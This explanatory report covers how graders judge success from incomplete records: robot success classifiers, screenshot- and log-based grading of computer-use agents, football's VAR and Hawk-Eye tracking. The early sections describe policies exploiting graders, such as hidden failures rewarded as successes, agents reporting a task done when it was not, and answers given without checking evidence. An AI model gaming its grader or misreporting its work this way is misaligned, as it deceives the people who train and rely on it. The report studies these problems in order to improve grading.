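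Other cases may be found among robots that learn from success classifiers, small networks that estimate from an image whether a task is done. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warned that a policy can learn to reach unfamiliar states that the classifier mistakes for success, and proposed asking a person to label a modest number of them. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes the same problem and offers a method that adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure. For some tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the researchers recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives before training the classifier.

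Engineers therefore treat exploitation of image classifiers as a routine hazard. But these accounts don't show that the picture lacked the information needed to judge success, since a classifier can also be fooled by a picture that would not fool a person. The remedy depends on which happened, because extra examples can't help a classifier tell a hovering hand from a real grasp if both produce the same image. A person couldn't label that image reliably either without more information, such as what they would see standing next to the robot.

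The record is arguably thin. The one famous case is nine years old, and its developers fixed it by drawing lines on the scene. Luo and colleagues chose tasks with decoys, and even then their results varied. In their experiments with noise patterns, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, and in none of the six drawer runs that used another reward model, LIV. In the main drawer experiment, training on Robometer still made the robot succeed more often, so the policy improved if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than opening none.

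A developer with only the grader's view would not recognise a camera-gap case. Suppose the developer's camera in the drawer experiment had shown that a drawer opened but not which one. Wrong-drawer failures would have looked like successes, and the apparent success rate would have risen from 31% to 52% after training on Robometer, but only to 47% after training on the truth. The developer would have chosen the Robometer-trained policy, which had a lower real success rate and more wrong-drawer failures, and would have had no failure to report.

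Public test sets don't fill this gap. Liang and colleagues, whose survey introduced RRM-Bench-1K, say that ordinary collections of robot attempts contain few cases where a robot makes the right motion but doesn't get the right result, and don't label videos in which no view settles the outcome. RRM-Bench-1K does label such videos, but it tests graders on finished recordings and doesn't train policies against those graders.

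There is also an indirect reason to expect exploitation. A grader must give a hidden failure that looks exactly like a success the same score as a success. If a policy sometimes fails visibly, that score will usually be above average, the condition that correctly predicted the drawer results. So if the policy already produces hidden failures occasionally, and they can replace its visible ones, training should make them more common. We don't know how often policies start out that way, and we can't infer it from a shortage of reported cases, because the recordings would look much the same whether exploitation was rare or widespread.

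## Does the same problem arise with screenshots and logs?

A computer-use agent is software that clicks, types and runs commands for a user. Its graders usually work from a record of what it did, and that record, like a video, can leave out the fact that should decide the grade.

The agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot and chooses an action, the software carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The record is a by-product of this loop. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts at tasks on emulated Android phones for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. For each step, they stored a screenshot, the action, a description of the elements on the screen, and the agent's written reasoning.

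Screenshots and logs often leave out the fact that decides whether a task succeeded. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, point to saved files, settings and background processes, and note that even people struggle to judge some tasks from the screen alone. For a task on a website, the deciding fact may be in a database on someone else's server. Command logs contain only what the commands printed, so the software-installing assistant described earlier could hide its errors.

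### Angle, timing and resolution on a screen

In screenshots, the closest equivalent to a camera angle is which page or window is open. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to add songs to a playing queue. It added them through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot shows the songs there. The attempt succeeded, yet at least four of five automatic grading methods marked it as a failure. Training on those grades would teach the agent to open the queue just so that a screenshot shows the songs.

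Screenshots usually come once per action, so anything that appears and disappears between two of them is lost. Cui and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb on a desktop computer. One screenshot shows the switch off. The agent clicked, but the menu closed before the next screenshot, which shows only the desktop. The agent reported success, but the switch was still off.

A grader can also go wrong by relying too heavily on the last screenshot. Wang and colleagues examined 48 attempts that at least four of the five methods misjudged when using GPT-5-mini. In 12 of them, this led the methods to miss an earlier success, such as an agent creating a folder and then moving to another screen.

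Resolution matters because much of the evidence is small text. GPT-5-mini graded with 91.2% accuracy when given 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution. With roughly the same amount of compute, it graded with 86.6% accuracy when given up to 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth of the original resolution. However, only 12 of the 931 attempts had more than 48 screenshots, so the result may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

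Unlike a robot recorded on video, an agent graded from screenshots and logs writes part of its own record. A grader who reads "I have enabled Do Not Disturb" next to an ambiguous screenshot may take the sentence as evidence, although the policy under test wrote it.

### A form that the server rejected

Suppose an agent has to submit a leave request on a company website. It fills in the dates and clicks Submit. The page displays "Request submitted" before the server has replied, so that the site feels fast. The system takes a screenshot, the agent reports that it has finished, and the attempt ends. Two seconds later the server rejects the request because the dates overlap with an earlier one, and the page changes to an error message that nobody records.

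The record correctly shows that the agent clicked and the page displayed the message, but it is incomplete. Unlike a sharper screenshot, one taken a few seconds later would help, and so would opening the list of requests the server has accepted.

Suppose the server rejects 30% of first submissions. A hasty policy always stops at the message. A careful policy waits for the reply and corrects two-thirds of the rejected requests, but the other third end in a visible error.

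| | Hasty policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the server accepts | 70% | 90% |
| Average score from the last screenshot | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average score from the server's records | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Training on the last screenshot would favour the hasty policy, which is deceptive inflation. As with the robot that sometimes dropped the ball in view, giving the ambiguous screenshot less credit doesn't help, because the careful policy would still end with the message on screen less often.

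Automatic graders make this kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues asked another agent to create a note with a given name and text. Both appeared in the editor, but the agent never saved the note, so the file did not exist. At least four of the five grading methods passed the attempt.

Benchmarks also differ on whether the agent must make the final click. *ComponentBench* (2026) checks the state of the page itself and requires a click on Apply or Save when the task needs one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the agent has found the right item and enough information to act, even if it never takes the final step. This may be a fair measure of navigation, but it would credit an agent that never sent the leave request.

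### Answers that the agent never checked

Many web tasks involve finding information rather than changing something on a site, and a good answer can hide that the agent didn't look anything up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people wrote a checklist of the facts an agent would need to see to justify an answer. An automatic grader then checked whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the screenshots showed the required facts, and whether the evidence supported the answer's main claims.

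An agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 61 of the 70 English tasks. It had seen the required evidence in 49 of those attempts, and its main claims were also supported in 39.

In one task, the user wanted a beginner-level data analytics certificate on the course website Coursera. The agent waited on the home page, opened no course, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The home page showed that the certificate existed, but not that it suited beginners.

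The recommendation was still sensible, so the 22 unsupported answers in the Gemini results are not necessarily false successes. An answer from memory can be right, especially about something that rarely changes. Answering from memory is much riskier for a price or a weather warning. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with reasonable inference.

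The screenshots are better suited to this question than to the leave request because they show most of what the agent saw, but reading them all is difficult. Nam and colleagues compared automatic grades with human labels on 126 attempts, using four categories: failure, success without the required evidence, success with unsupported claims, and fully supported success. They kept the grading model and the attempts the same and changed only what the model received.

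In their own method, a model first writes down the text and visual details in each screenshot, and the grader works from those notes. The table shows how often the grades matched the human labels, by the number of steps in the attempt.

| What the grader receives | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes on every screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
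| Screenshots in small groups | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Agreement ranged from 58% to 72% across the versions that used raw images. The notes came from the same screenshots, so they added no new facts. Much of the error therefore came from how the grader read the record. Reducing the images loses detail, and splitting them into groups makes it harder to connect an early page with the final answer.

The notes can also omit evidence. One agent recommended a table and described its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The notes left out those details, and none of the three grading models that Nam and colleagues tried recognised that the answer was supported.

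### How reliably people grade these records

In Wang and colleagues' study, nine graduate students labelled the agent's attempts at phone tasks, with two to four students judging each attempt. They could play the screenshots as a video, step through them, and read the agent's actions and reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. Since about half the attempts succeeded, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.77.

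Agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, since two people who see "Request submitted" will probably both pass the attempt. Comparing human labels with the state of the device is more informative. AndroidWorld is a benchmark with programs that check the phone directly, and on the attempts drawn from it, those programs matched the final human labels 94.6% of the time. Where they disagreed, either the people or the programs could have been wrong.

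A re-check of another collection, AgentRewardBench, found more errors. Human experts had already labelled its 1,302 web attempts. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set aside the 707 attempts that ran over their step limit. The original annotators had passed 312 of the other 595. One expert reviewed a random sample of 30 from the passes that the paper describes as high quality, and rejected eight.

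The paper calls this a false positive rate of about 27%. That term normally means the share of failures that a grader wrongly passes, but this figure is the share of passes that the expert considered wrong. With only 30 attempts, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. The sample also included no attempts that the first annotators had marked as failures, so it can't show how often they were too harsh.

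Some of the eight rejections may reflect stricter rules, because the expert applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines. In the published example, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. That mistake was visible in the record, so a missing view doesn't explain why the first annotators passed it.

Rosset and colleagues also had pairs of annotators grade attempts from a different web benchmark. The paired annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time. The annotators then read an automatic grader's verdict and reasoning, and changed 34 of their judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One wrote, "I initially gave too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". This annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at a parcel collection point because the services sounded normal, although no screenshot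 showed them.

Some annotators may have deferred to the automatic grader, since 33 of the 34 changes moved towards its verdict. But the examples suggest that people fill gaps in a record with what usually happens. An agent that produces plausible work could benefit from that habit without doing the task.

### Graders that inspect the machine

A grader with access to the computer can check the missing fact directly. Cui and colleagues built one that works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

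1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain errors.
2. If that is inconclusive, it calls up earlier screenshots.
3. If it is still unsure, it runs commands or operates the computer itself.

In the Do Not Disturb case, the earlier screenshots didn't settle the question, so the grader opened the menu and found the switch off.

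Cui and colleagues tested several graders on attempts at 361 desktop tasks by a strong agent and a much weaker one. All the graders used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the graders' accuracy against labels from the benchmark's test programs, with human corrections.

| What the grader uses | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions and text | 84.7% | 85.3% |
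| Mainly probing the machine (an earlier system, ProRe) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| The record first, then probing if needed | 92.9% | 93.4% |

For the strong agent, the three-stage grader made fewer than half as many errors as the best grader that used only the record. Adding the agent's own account slightly improved grading for the strong agent and slightly worsened it for the weak one, but each difference is only four or five attempts.

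These graders differ in several ways, so a better test of probing is to compare the same grader with and without it. Without the tools for interacting with the machine, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% for the strong agent and from 85.0% to 79.2% for the weak one. These figures are lower than those in the table because they use the test programs' verdicts without human corrections. Most of the benefit came from operating the interface as a user would. Removing only the ability to run commands lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for the strong agent.

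In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent had to record one video but recorded three. Two graders passed the attempt, but a third, which read the app's stored media, rejected it. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) has a grader write down the conditions for success before checking them on the machine. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests graders instructed to verify an agent's claim of completion against the current state of its environment.

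Better grading also appears to produce better policies. Cui and colleagues trained an agent that initially succeeded on 22.4% of the desktop tasks. It reached 34.3% with their grader's verdicts as the reward and 30.5% with those of ProRe, the best alternative. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on phones, where training on checks of the phone's state led to 36.8% success across 116 tasks, while training on each of three screenshot-based graders led to between 26.4% and 30.2%. The state checks also measured the final success rates, which gave the policy trained on them an advantage. Neither group reports whether false successes became more common during training, so the lower scores could come from noisy rewards rather than exploitation.

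Checking the machine's state can still give the wrong answer if the check is badly designed. The desktop benchmark's test programs rejected 34 of the strong agent's attempts that two human reviewers both considered successful. In one case, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the program's list of acceptable names didn't include "Mount Huashan.jpg".

A check at the end can also miss temporary harm, such as an agent exposing a private file and then restricting access again. The grader has to access the machine before anyone resets it, and its own commands could delete files or change settings. Cui and colleagues recommend running the grader in an isolated environment with limited permissions. To check the leave request, the grader would also need an account that can see which requests the server accepted.

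## How much do extra camera angles and replay improve referees' decisions?

A grader that can look up which leave requests a server accepted doesn't need a better screenshot. Football officials have no such record, so they must judge whether the ball touched a player's arm from their own view on the pitch and the camera footage. Since the 2016/17 season, some competitions have used a video assistant referee (VAR), an official who checks decisions on replay. Researchers and leagues have counted how many mistakes VAR corrects.

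### How a review works

The International Football Association Board, which writes the laws of football, sets out the procedure for video review in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*. The VAR sits in a video room with at least one assistant and a replay operator. According to the Asian Football Confederation's *A Guide To Video Assistance Referee*, the operator has access to all the broadcast feeds, so most of the extra angles are ones a broadcaster chose for people watching at home.

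1. The referee makes a decision as if there were no VAR, and may not leave the question open for the VAR to settle.
2. The VAR checks every goal, possible penalty and possible direct red card, and any case where the referee may have punished the wrong player. If nothing is wrong, the VAR usually says nothing.
3. If the VAR sees a probable "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident", the VAR tells the referee, who decides whether to hold a review.
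4. For a question of fact, such as whether a foul took place inside the penalty area, the referee usually relies on what the VAR reports. For a question of judgment, such as the force of a tackle, the referee usually goes to a monitor beside the pitch.
5. The referee makes the final decision, and changes the original one only if the video clearly shows a clear and obvious error.

Video assistant referee (VAR) reviews have no time limit. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* added red cards that result from a clearly incorrect second yellow card to the list of reviewable decisions. Competitions may also let the VAR correct wrongly awarded corner kicks if this doesn't delay the restart.

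When the footage is inconclusive, the original decision stands. An update from the Premier League (2025), England's top division, describes a Newcastle goal against Arsenal. The officials on the pitch thought Joe Willock had kept the ball in play before he set up the scorer. The VAR couldn't find a replay that showed whether the ball had gone out, so the goal stood. If the officials had ruled the ball out, the VAR would have had no grounds to overturn that decision either.

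Officials also have to decide how far back to look. When Bournemouth played Newcastle in January 2025, a Newcastle player tried to clear the ball, a Bournemouth player intercepted it, and Bournemouth scored. The replay showed that the ball had been out of play before the clearance. The VAR treated everything since then as one attack and recommended disallowing the goal. On the same replay, the goal would have stood if the VAR had decided that the interception began a new attack. Western News (2026) reports that two disputed decisions at the 2026 World Cup reopened the argument about how far back officials should look.

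### What the early seasons showed

The largest study, *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz et al., 2021), covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries during the first two seasons of video review. VARs made 9,732 checks, or between four and five per match, and 795 of these (about one in twelve) led to a review. Referees went to the monitor in 534 reviews and relied on the VAR's information in the other 261.

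Referees' decisions were correct 92.1% of the time initially and 98.3% of the time after VAR intervention, so review removed nearly four-fifths of the errors. The median time was 22 seconds for a check, 62 seconds for a review at the monitor, and 15 seconds for a review without it.

These percentages cover only incidents on which experts agreed. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Psychology at the screen* that panels of five to ten referees judged which decisions were correct, and that the 2021 study left out "grey zone" incidents on which the referees did not all agree. Suppose one incident in ten was in the grey zone, and officials got half of those right both before and after review. Accuracy across all incidents would then have risen from 87.9% to 93.5%. The gain would be almost the same (5.6 percentage points instead of 6.2), but the error rate after review would be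 6.5% instead of 1.7%.

*Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) reports that an IFAB analysis of 804 trial matches found a similar improvement, from 93% to 98.9%. The analysis covers the same early period and may include some of the same matches, so it is not clearly independent evidence. More than two-thirds of the 804 matches had no review, and the VAR decisively affected the outcome of 8% of them.

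Installing the system does not guarantee this level of accuracy. Samuel and colleagues found that Israeli officials' initial results with VAR were not high compared with those of countries such as Italy. Israel had introduced the system in six months, although IFAB recommends twelve. The comparison suggests that results depend on the people as well as the cameras, but it can't show that the rushed preparation was the cause.

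Neither analysis isolates the value of an extra camera. A VAR sees more angles than the referee, but also gets repeated viewings, slow motion and more time, and works away from shouting players. A second official who watched one replay from the referee's own position might have caught some of the same errors. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show officials the same incidents from different numbers of cameras.

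### The Premier League's record

A Key Match Incidents (KMI) panel has judged Premier League officials' decisions since 2022/23. According to the Premier League, the panel has five members: three former players or coaches, one representative from the league, and one from Pro Ref, which runs refereeing in England. They watch video clips of each incident and vote on whether the on-field decision was correct. If they think it was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to intervene.

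The league and Pro Ref agree on the list of incidents, train the panellists and hold two of the panel's five votes, although the league calls the panel independent. Panellists also take the league's guidance into account, so "correct" partly means what people in English football expect.

The table's figures for the first 23 rounds come from the Premier League's *'Other leagues in the world look up to our referees'* (2025). The whole-season error totals come from the Miami Herald's *2025–26 Premier League Table Without Every Official VAR Error*, a Sports Illustrated article based on BBC Sport's list of the panel's verdicts. It gives 25 errors for 2025/26, seven more than the season before. The league gave supporters the whole-season delay figures at a meeting, as reported in Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026).

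| Period | Correct on the field | Correct after review | VAR errors | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24, first 23 rounds | 85% | 96% | 20 | 66 s |
| 2024/25, first 23 rounds | 86% | 96% | 13 | 40 s |
| 2024/25, whole season | – | – | 18 | 28 s |
| 2025/26, whole season | – | – | 25 | 38 s |
| 2026/27, first two rounds | 84% | 96% | – | – |

On these figures, review removes about 70% of on-field errors, somewhat less than in the 2021 study. Accuracy before review is also lower, probably because the panel considers only important incidents, while the earlier study counted every check and left out the disputed ones.

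Of the 13 VAR errors in early 2024/25, four were wrong interventions, so the other nine were missed ones. Sports Illustrated gives no such split for 2025/26, but most of the errors it describes are penalties or red cards that the VAR failed to recommend. The rise from 18 errors to 25 is small enough to be chance. Over 380 matches, it is a change from one error every 21 matches to one every 15.

The trend in delays is unclear. The league reported an average of 40 seconds per match after 25 of the 38 rounds of 2024/25. A full-season average of 28 seconds would require an average of about five seconds in the remaining 13 rounds, which is hard to believe, so the two figures probably measure different things. By the newer measure, delays averaged 37 seconds in the first months of 2026/27, almost the same as the season before.

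The average delay per match is also a poor guide to how long people wait when VAR holds up play. VARs intervened in about three out of ten matches in early 2024/25. If those interventions had caused the whole delay, each would have taken more than two minutes on average. The true figure is lower because some checks delay play without leading to an intervention.

Newcastle supporters would like a time limit on reviews, most often of 30 or 60 seconds. The league replied that some correct decisions take a long time because officials need to review many angles. For example, checking a possible penalty that also involves an offside might take 33 seconds, and a 30-second limit would cut the check off. In the trust's summer survey, 95% of supporters were unhappy with how long decisions took and 67% with their accuracy.

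VARs have already made both kinds of mistake in the new season. In the second round, according to the Premier League, the panel voted unanimously that the VAR should have recommended a penalty for a reckless challenge in the last minutes of a match. Two rounds later, a VAR's intervention changed a correct outcome to an incorrect one.

### The Manchester derby

On 13 September 2026, Erling Haaland scored the only goal in Manchester City's win at Manchester United. The officials on the pitch disallowed it because they thought he was offside, meaning too far forward when his teammate played the ball. The video assistant referee (VAR) used semi-automated offside technology, which measured him as three centimetres onside, and recommended that the goal stand.

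But another City player, Enzo Fernandez, was clearly offside and had dived to head the same cross, missing it just before it reached Haaland. Defector's *The Premier League Has Its First VAR Disaster Of The Season* (2026) quotes the offside law, under which a player can commit an offence without touching the ball, for instance by clearly trying to play it in a way that affects an opponent. The VAR established that Fernandez had not touched the ball and did not send the referee to the monitor.

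Pro Ref admitted an "error of judgment" that evening (Naharnet, 2026, *Referees body admits 'error of judgment' after Haaland goal against Man United*). The KMI panel later agreed unanimously that the intervention was wrong (Mitchell, 2026, *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error*). Howard Webb, who runs refereeing at Pro Ref, blamed "tunnel vision". The VAR had concentrated on Haaland's position and never properly assessed Fernandez's effect on the defence (Babalola, 2026, *EPL*).

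This was an error of attention and judgment that another camera would not have prevented. The footage showed the dive, and the VAR had examined it closely enough to rule out a touch. The original decision was wrong about Haaland but right to disallow the goal. The review corrected the mistake about Haaland and then wrongly allowed the goal.

The defender Lisandro Martínez said afterwards that he had gone towards Fernandez because Fernandez was in front of him, which left Haaland free. His reason mattered, but no camera could have shown it, so officials have to infer from a replay why a defender ran where he did.

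### Who chooses what the referee sees

Going to the monitor is meant to let referees judge an incident for themselves. Walker and colleagues counted how often referees changed their decisions there, using match reports from all 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25. Video assistant referees sent referees to the monitor 250 times. In five cases, the referee hadn't seen the incident and so had no original decision to change. In the other 245, referees reversed their decision 233 times (95%) and kept it 12 times.

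VARs may recommend a review only when the mistake is plain, or referees may defer to a colleague who has seen more of the footage. Either would explain the reversal rate, so the rate can't show which is happening. But referees made the final decision on all 70 interventions in early 2024/25, and four wrong ones still went through, so leaving the decision to them is an imperfect safeguard.

Walker and colleagues tested whether five outside factors predicted the referee's choice: the season, whether the decision concerned the home team, the score, the time in the match and the size of the crowd. None did, but referees stood by their decisions only 12 times, so the study could have missed a large effect. Its estimate for home teams is compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of keeping a decision to a nearly tenfold increase.

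Nine of the 12 decisions that referees kept concerned the home team, but this could be chance. Of all the reviewed decisions, 60% concerned the home team, and at that rate nine or more out of 12 would occur almost a quarter of the time. Walker and colleagues suggest that the home crowd near the monitor may have influenced the referees, but season and attendance did not predict how often VARs intervened.

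The relationship between the referee and the VAR may matter more than the crowd. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the top Dutch league in which younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. This is some evidence that referees don't automatically defer to VARs. They may recognise weak recommendations, or they may give too much weight to the VAR's rank.

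By the time referees reach the monitor, they know that the VAR thinks they probably made a serious mistake, and the VAR has described what the replay shows. The VAR then selects the best angle and playback speed. Referees can ask for others, but they may not know that a more informative angle exists.

UEFA, which governs European football, recommends showing the footage in a fixed order:

1. The clearest angle of the alleged offence, frozen if necessary at the moment of contact.
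2. A close view, usually replayed two or three times at half speed.
3. A wide view, replayed two or three times at normal speed, including the build-up and the seconds afterwards.
4. The most conclusive image in support of the referee's final decision.

The third step gives some protection against the harsher judgments that slow motion produced in one of the experiments described earlier. But the sequence begins with the case for an offence and includes no step that shows the angle that best supports the original decision. The last image is meant to support a conclusion, which may help explain it to the public but is a poor test of it.

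The benefit of extra angles depends on how someone chooses among them, and poor selection can even make extra cameras a disadvantage. Suppose that a fair tackle has a 20% chance of looking like a foul from any one camera, and that the cameras mislead independently. With six cameras, the chance that at least one shows an apparent foul is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. An official who weighs all six will usually see that most show a fair tackle, but a referee who sees only the most incriminating one will not. This example exaggerates the risk, because real cameras are not independent and VARs are supposed to weigh every angle before recommending a review.

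Referees can still reject what the VAR suggests. In January 2025, a VAR sent referee Rob Jones to the monitor to review possible violent conduct by a Bournemouth player against Chelsea's Marc Cucurella. Jones found no conclusive evidence of excessive force or hair-pulling and gave a yellow card instead of a red. Earlier that season, replays had clearly shown a Southampton player pulling Cucurella's hair, and the referee sent him off. The two players may have behaved differently, but the punishments also depended on how clearly the replays showed what happened.

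### What the error counts leave out

The Premier League counts a VAR error only if the VAR should have acted differently, so its total leaves out some wrong decisions. In the fourth round of 2026/27, for example, the panel thought that a referee had wrongly awarded a penalty against Ezri Konsa, but that the mistake wasn't clear and obvious. By the panel's standard, the VAR was therefore right to let the penalty stand.

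In early 2024/25, referees made 64 wrong decisions and their assistants made 35. VARs correctly overturned 66 of these 99, leaving 33. Only nine of those counted as missed interventions, so the panel considered about 24 more decisions wrong without blaming the VAR, either because they fell below the threshold for intervention or because the rules did not allow a review.

Adding the four wrong interventions gives 37 wrong final decisions, but the league's percentages give only about 28. If 99 mistakes are 14% of all incidents, there were about 700 incidents, and 4% of 700 is 28. The second round of 2026/27 has a similar but smaller discrepancy. Officials got 16 of 21 decisions right on the field and VARs corrected two, which makes 18, or 86%, but the league reports 90%. The league evidently counts some outcomes in a way that can't be worked out from these totals, so the 96% figure is only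 approximate.

Errors that no camera recorded are harder to estimate. In May 2026, Manchester United's Benjamin Šeško scored against Liverpool after the ball appeared to brush his fingertips. A goal doesn't count if the scorer handles the ball immediately beforehand, even by accident. The officials found no conclusive footage during the match, so the goal stood. The panel did not count the decision as an error, though it was one if Šeško touched the ball.

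Suppose the panel examines 1,000 incidents and finds 140 wrong decisions before review and 40 afterwards, but both times misses another 20 that no camera reveals. Reported accuracy rises from 86% to 96%, while true accuracy rises from 84% to 94%. The gain of ten percentage points is accurate in this case because the VAR can't correct the hidden errors either, so they lower true accuracy by the same amount before and after review.

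The gain is overstated when the VAR and the panel make the same mistake because of a misleading picture. A researcher who used motion capture to study offside judgments wrote in The Conversation that, from one camera position, an attacker who was offside sometimes appeared level with the defender. The league said in February 2025 that factual offside decisions had been 100% accurate after review that season, but a panel that relied on the same pictures as the VAR would have missed any errors those pictures caused.

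If ten of the 100 apparent corrections in the example were really correct decisions that the VAR had wrongly overturned, the true gain would be eight points instead of ten. Each one would count twice, because the panel would have marked the correct original decision as wrong and the incorrect revised decision as correct.

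## How accurate are automatic tracking systems, and how do they fail?

Some decisions in sport depend only on position, such as whether a ball touched a line, crossed a goal line or passed over home plate. For many of these, a computer now works out the position from several cameras at once, instead of officials judging a replay. Sony's Hawk-Eye makes the best-known system, and variants of it track balls in tennis, football and baseball.

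### From several pictures to one position

Engineers first calibrate the cameras, which means working out exactly where each one is, where it points and how its lens bends the picture. During play, according to *ELC How it Works* (2016), the tennis system combines the pictures from the calibrated cameras into a three-dimensional path and calculates where the ball touched the court. The steps are:

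1. Software finds the ball in each camera's picture. One picture gives only a line of sight, with the ball somewhere along it.
2. The software locates the ball where the lines of sight from different cameras cross. This is triangulation.
3. It repeats this for every frame and fits a path through the positions.
4. It calculates from the path which patch of court the ball touched, and compares that patch with the line.

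Small errors keep the lines of sight from crossing exactly, so the software looks for the position that fits all the pictures best. A common method chooses the point X that minimises

Σ (where camera i saw the ball − where camera i would see a ball at X)², summed over the cameras

The same geometry works for a footballer's limbs once software has marked the shoulders, knees and feet in each picture. But a shoulder under a shirt has no sharp edge, so its position is less certain than a ball's.

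More pictures reduce random errors. If a single measurement is typically 6 mm off, the average of nine independent ones is typically 2 mm off. Averaging doesn't reduce calibration errors, which shift every measurement the same way. The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth* quotes Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, on the need to measure the lines and height of each court, because courts aren't flat. If the surface is 2 mm lower than in the computer's model, a ball coming down at 15 degrees lands 2/tan 15°, or about 7 mm, farther along than the system calculates.

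The cameras usually miss the bounce because it falls between frames. A 150 mph serve travels 67 metres a second, or 56 cm per frame at 120 frames a second. The mark in the replay graphic is therefore calculated from the ball's path.

### Means, maximums and figures that could be either

When the International Tennis Federation (ITF) tested Hawk-Eye against a high-speed camera on the court in 2006, it found a mean error of 2.6 mm. Hawk-Eye's website later gave a mean error of 3.6 mm.

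Collins and Evans (2008), in *You cannot be serious!*, estimated how large the occasional big errors might be. They found no published figure for the spread of errors, so they assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve). A mean error of 3.6 mm then implies a standard deviation of 1.25 × 3.6 = 4.5 mm. One call in 20 would be off by more than about 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm.

The ITF's rules at the time allowed an average error of up to 5 mm and a single error of up to 10 mm. They also allowed a wrong call if the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge. A system could therefore meet the requirement of 100% correct decisions even if it got the hardest ones wrong. A full test used about 100 bounces, and only around a tenth of them landed that close to the line.

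Those rules also suggest that Collins and Evans's bell curve overstates how often the largest errors occur. With a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.6% of errors would exceed 10 mm, so a system would have a 93% chance of failing a 100-bounce test on that limit alone. With the 2006 mean error of 2.6 mm, the chance would be about 19%. Collins and Evans warn that physical limits might prevent the largest errors and that their figures may not describe Hawk-Eye's real performance.

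Even the smaller mean error leaves close calls uncertain. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye ruled a shot by Rafael Nadal in by 1 mm, although it looked out to the umpire and his opponent, Roger Federer. If errors are normally distributed with a mean absolute error of 2.6 mm, and the ball was equally likely to land anywhere near the edge, there is a 38% chance that it was out.

*Hawk-Eye blames freak 'occlusion' for goal-line technology error* (Ostlere, 2020) gives the accuracy of football's goal-line technology as "within 3.6mm". That sounds like a maximum error, but it is the same number as Hawk-Eye's mean error for tennis. If the football figure is also a mean, a sizeable share of measurements are off by more than 3.6mm.

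Major League Baseball has given more detail about the system that checks whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a hitter is expected to swing.

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, ITF tests in 2006 | 2.6 mm | Mean error |
| Tennis, Hawk-Eye's website by 2008 | 3.6 mm | Mean error |
| Tennis, ITF limits in 2008 | 5 mm | Largest permitted mean |
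| Tennis, ITF limits in 2008 | 10 mm | Largest permitted single error |
| Football goal line, press report in 2020 | 3.6 mm | Not stated |
| Baseball, 2026 | 4.1 mm | Median error |
| Baseball, 2026 | 9.9 mm | Limit for 95% of pitches |
| Baseball, 2026 | 12 mm | Limit for 99% of pitches |

A bell curve with baseball's median error would give limits of about 12 mm and 16 mm. The league's limits are tighter, which is another sign that very large errors are rarer than a bell curve implies, at least when the cameras can see the ball.

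The tennis limits in the table date from when there was a single standard. ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) introduced gold, silver and bronze levels, with gold for events such as the Grand Slams, so ITF approval can now mean any of three levels of performance.

### What the graphic leaves out

Collins and Evans object mainly to how Hawk-Eye's decisions are presented. Viewers see a smooth animation of a ball meeting a line and can easily mistake it for a recording, but a computer has drawn it from imperfect data. Nothing in the animation distinguishes a call with 1 mm to spare from one with 10 cm. During the 2008 Australian Open, viewers who saw a Hawk-Eye decision did not also see an ordinary replay, so they had nothing to compare it with.

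The line's position is also imprecise, because paint on grass has no edge that anyone could locate to a millimetre. A furry ball has the same problem. Collins and Evans conclude that at Wimbledon "there is no such thing as 'in by one millimeter'". They propose drawing a circle of possible error around the ball, stating a confidence level with each call, and putting a "health warning" on every simulation.

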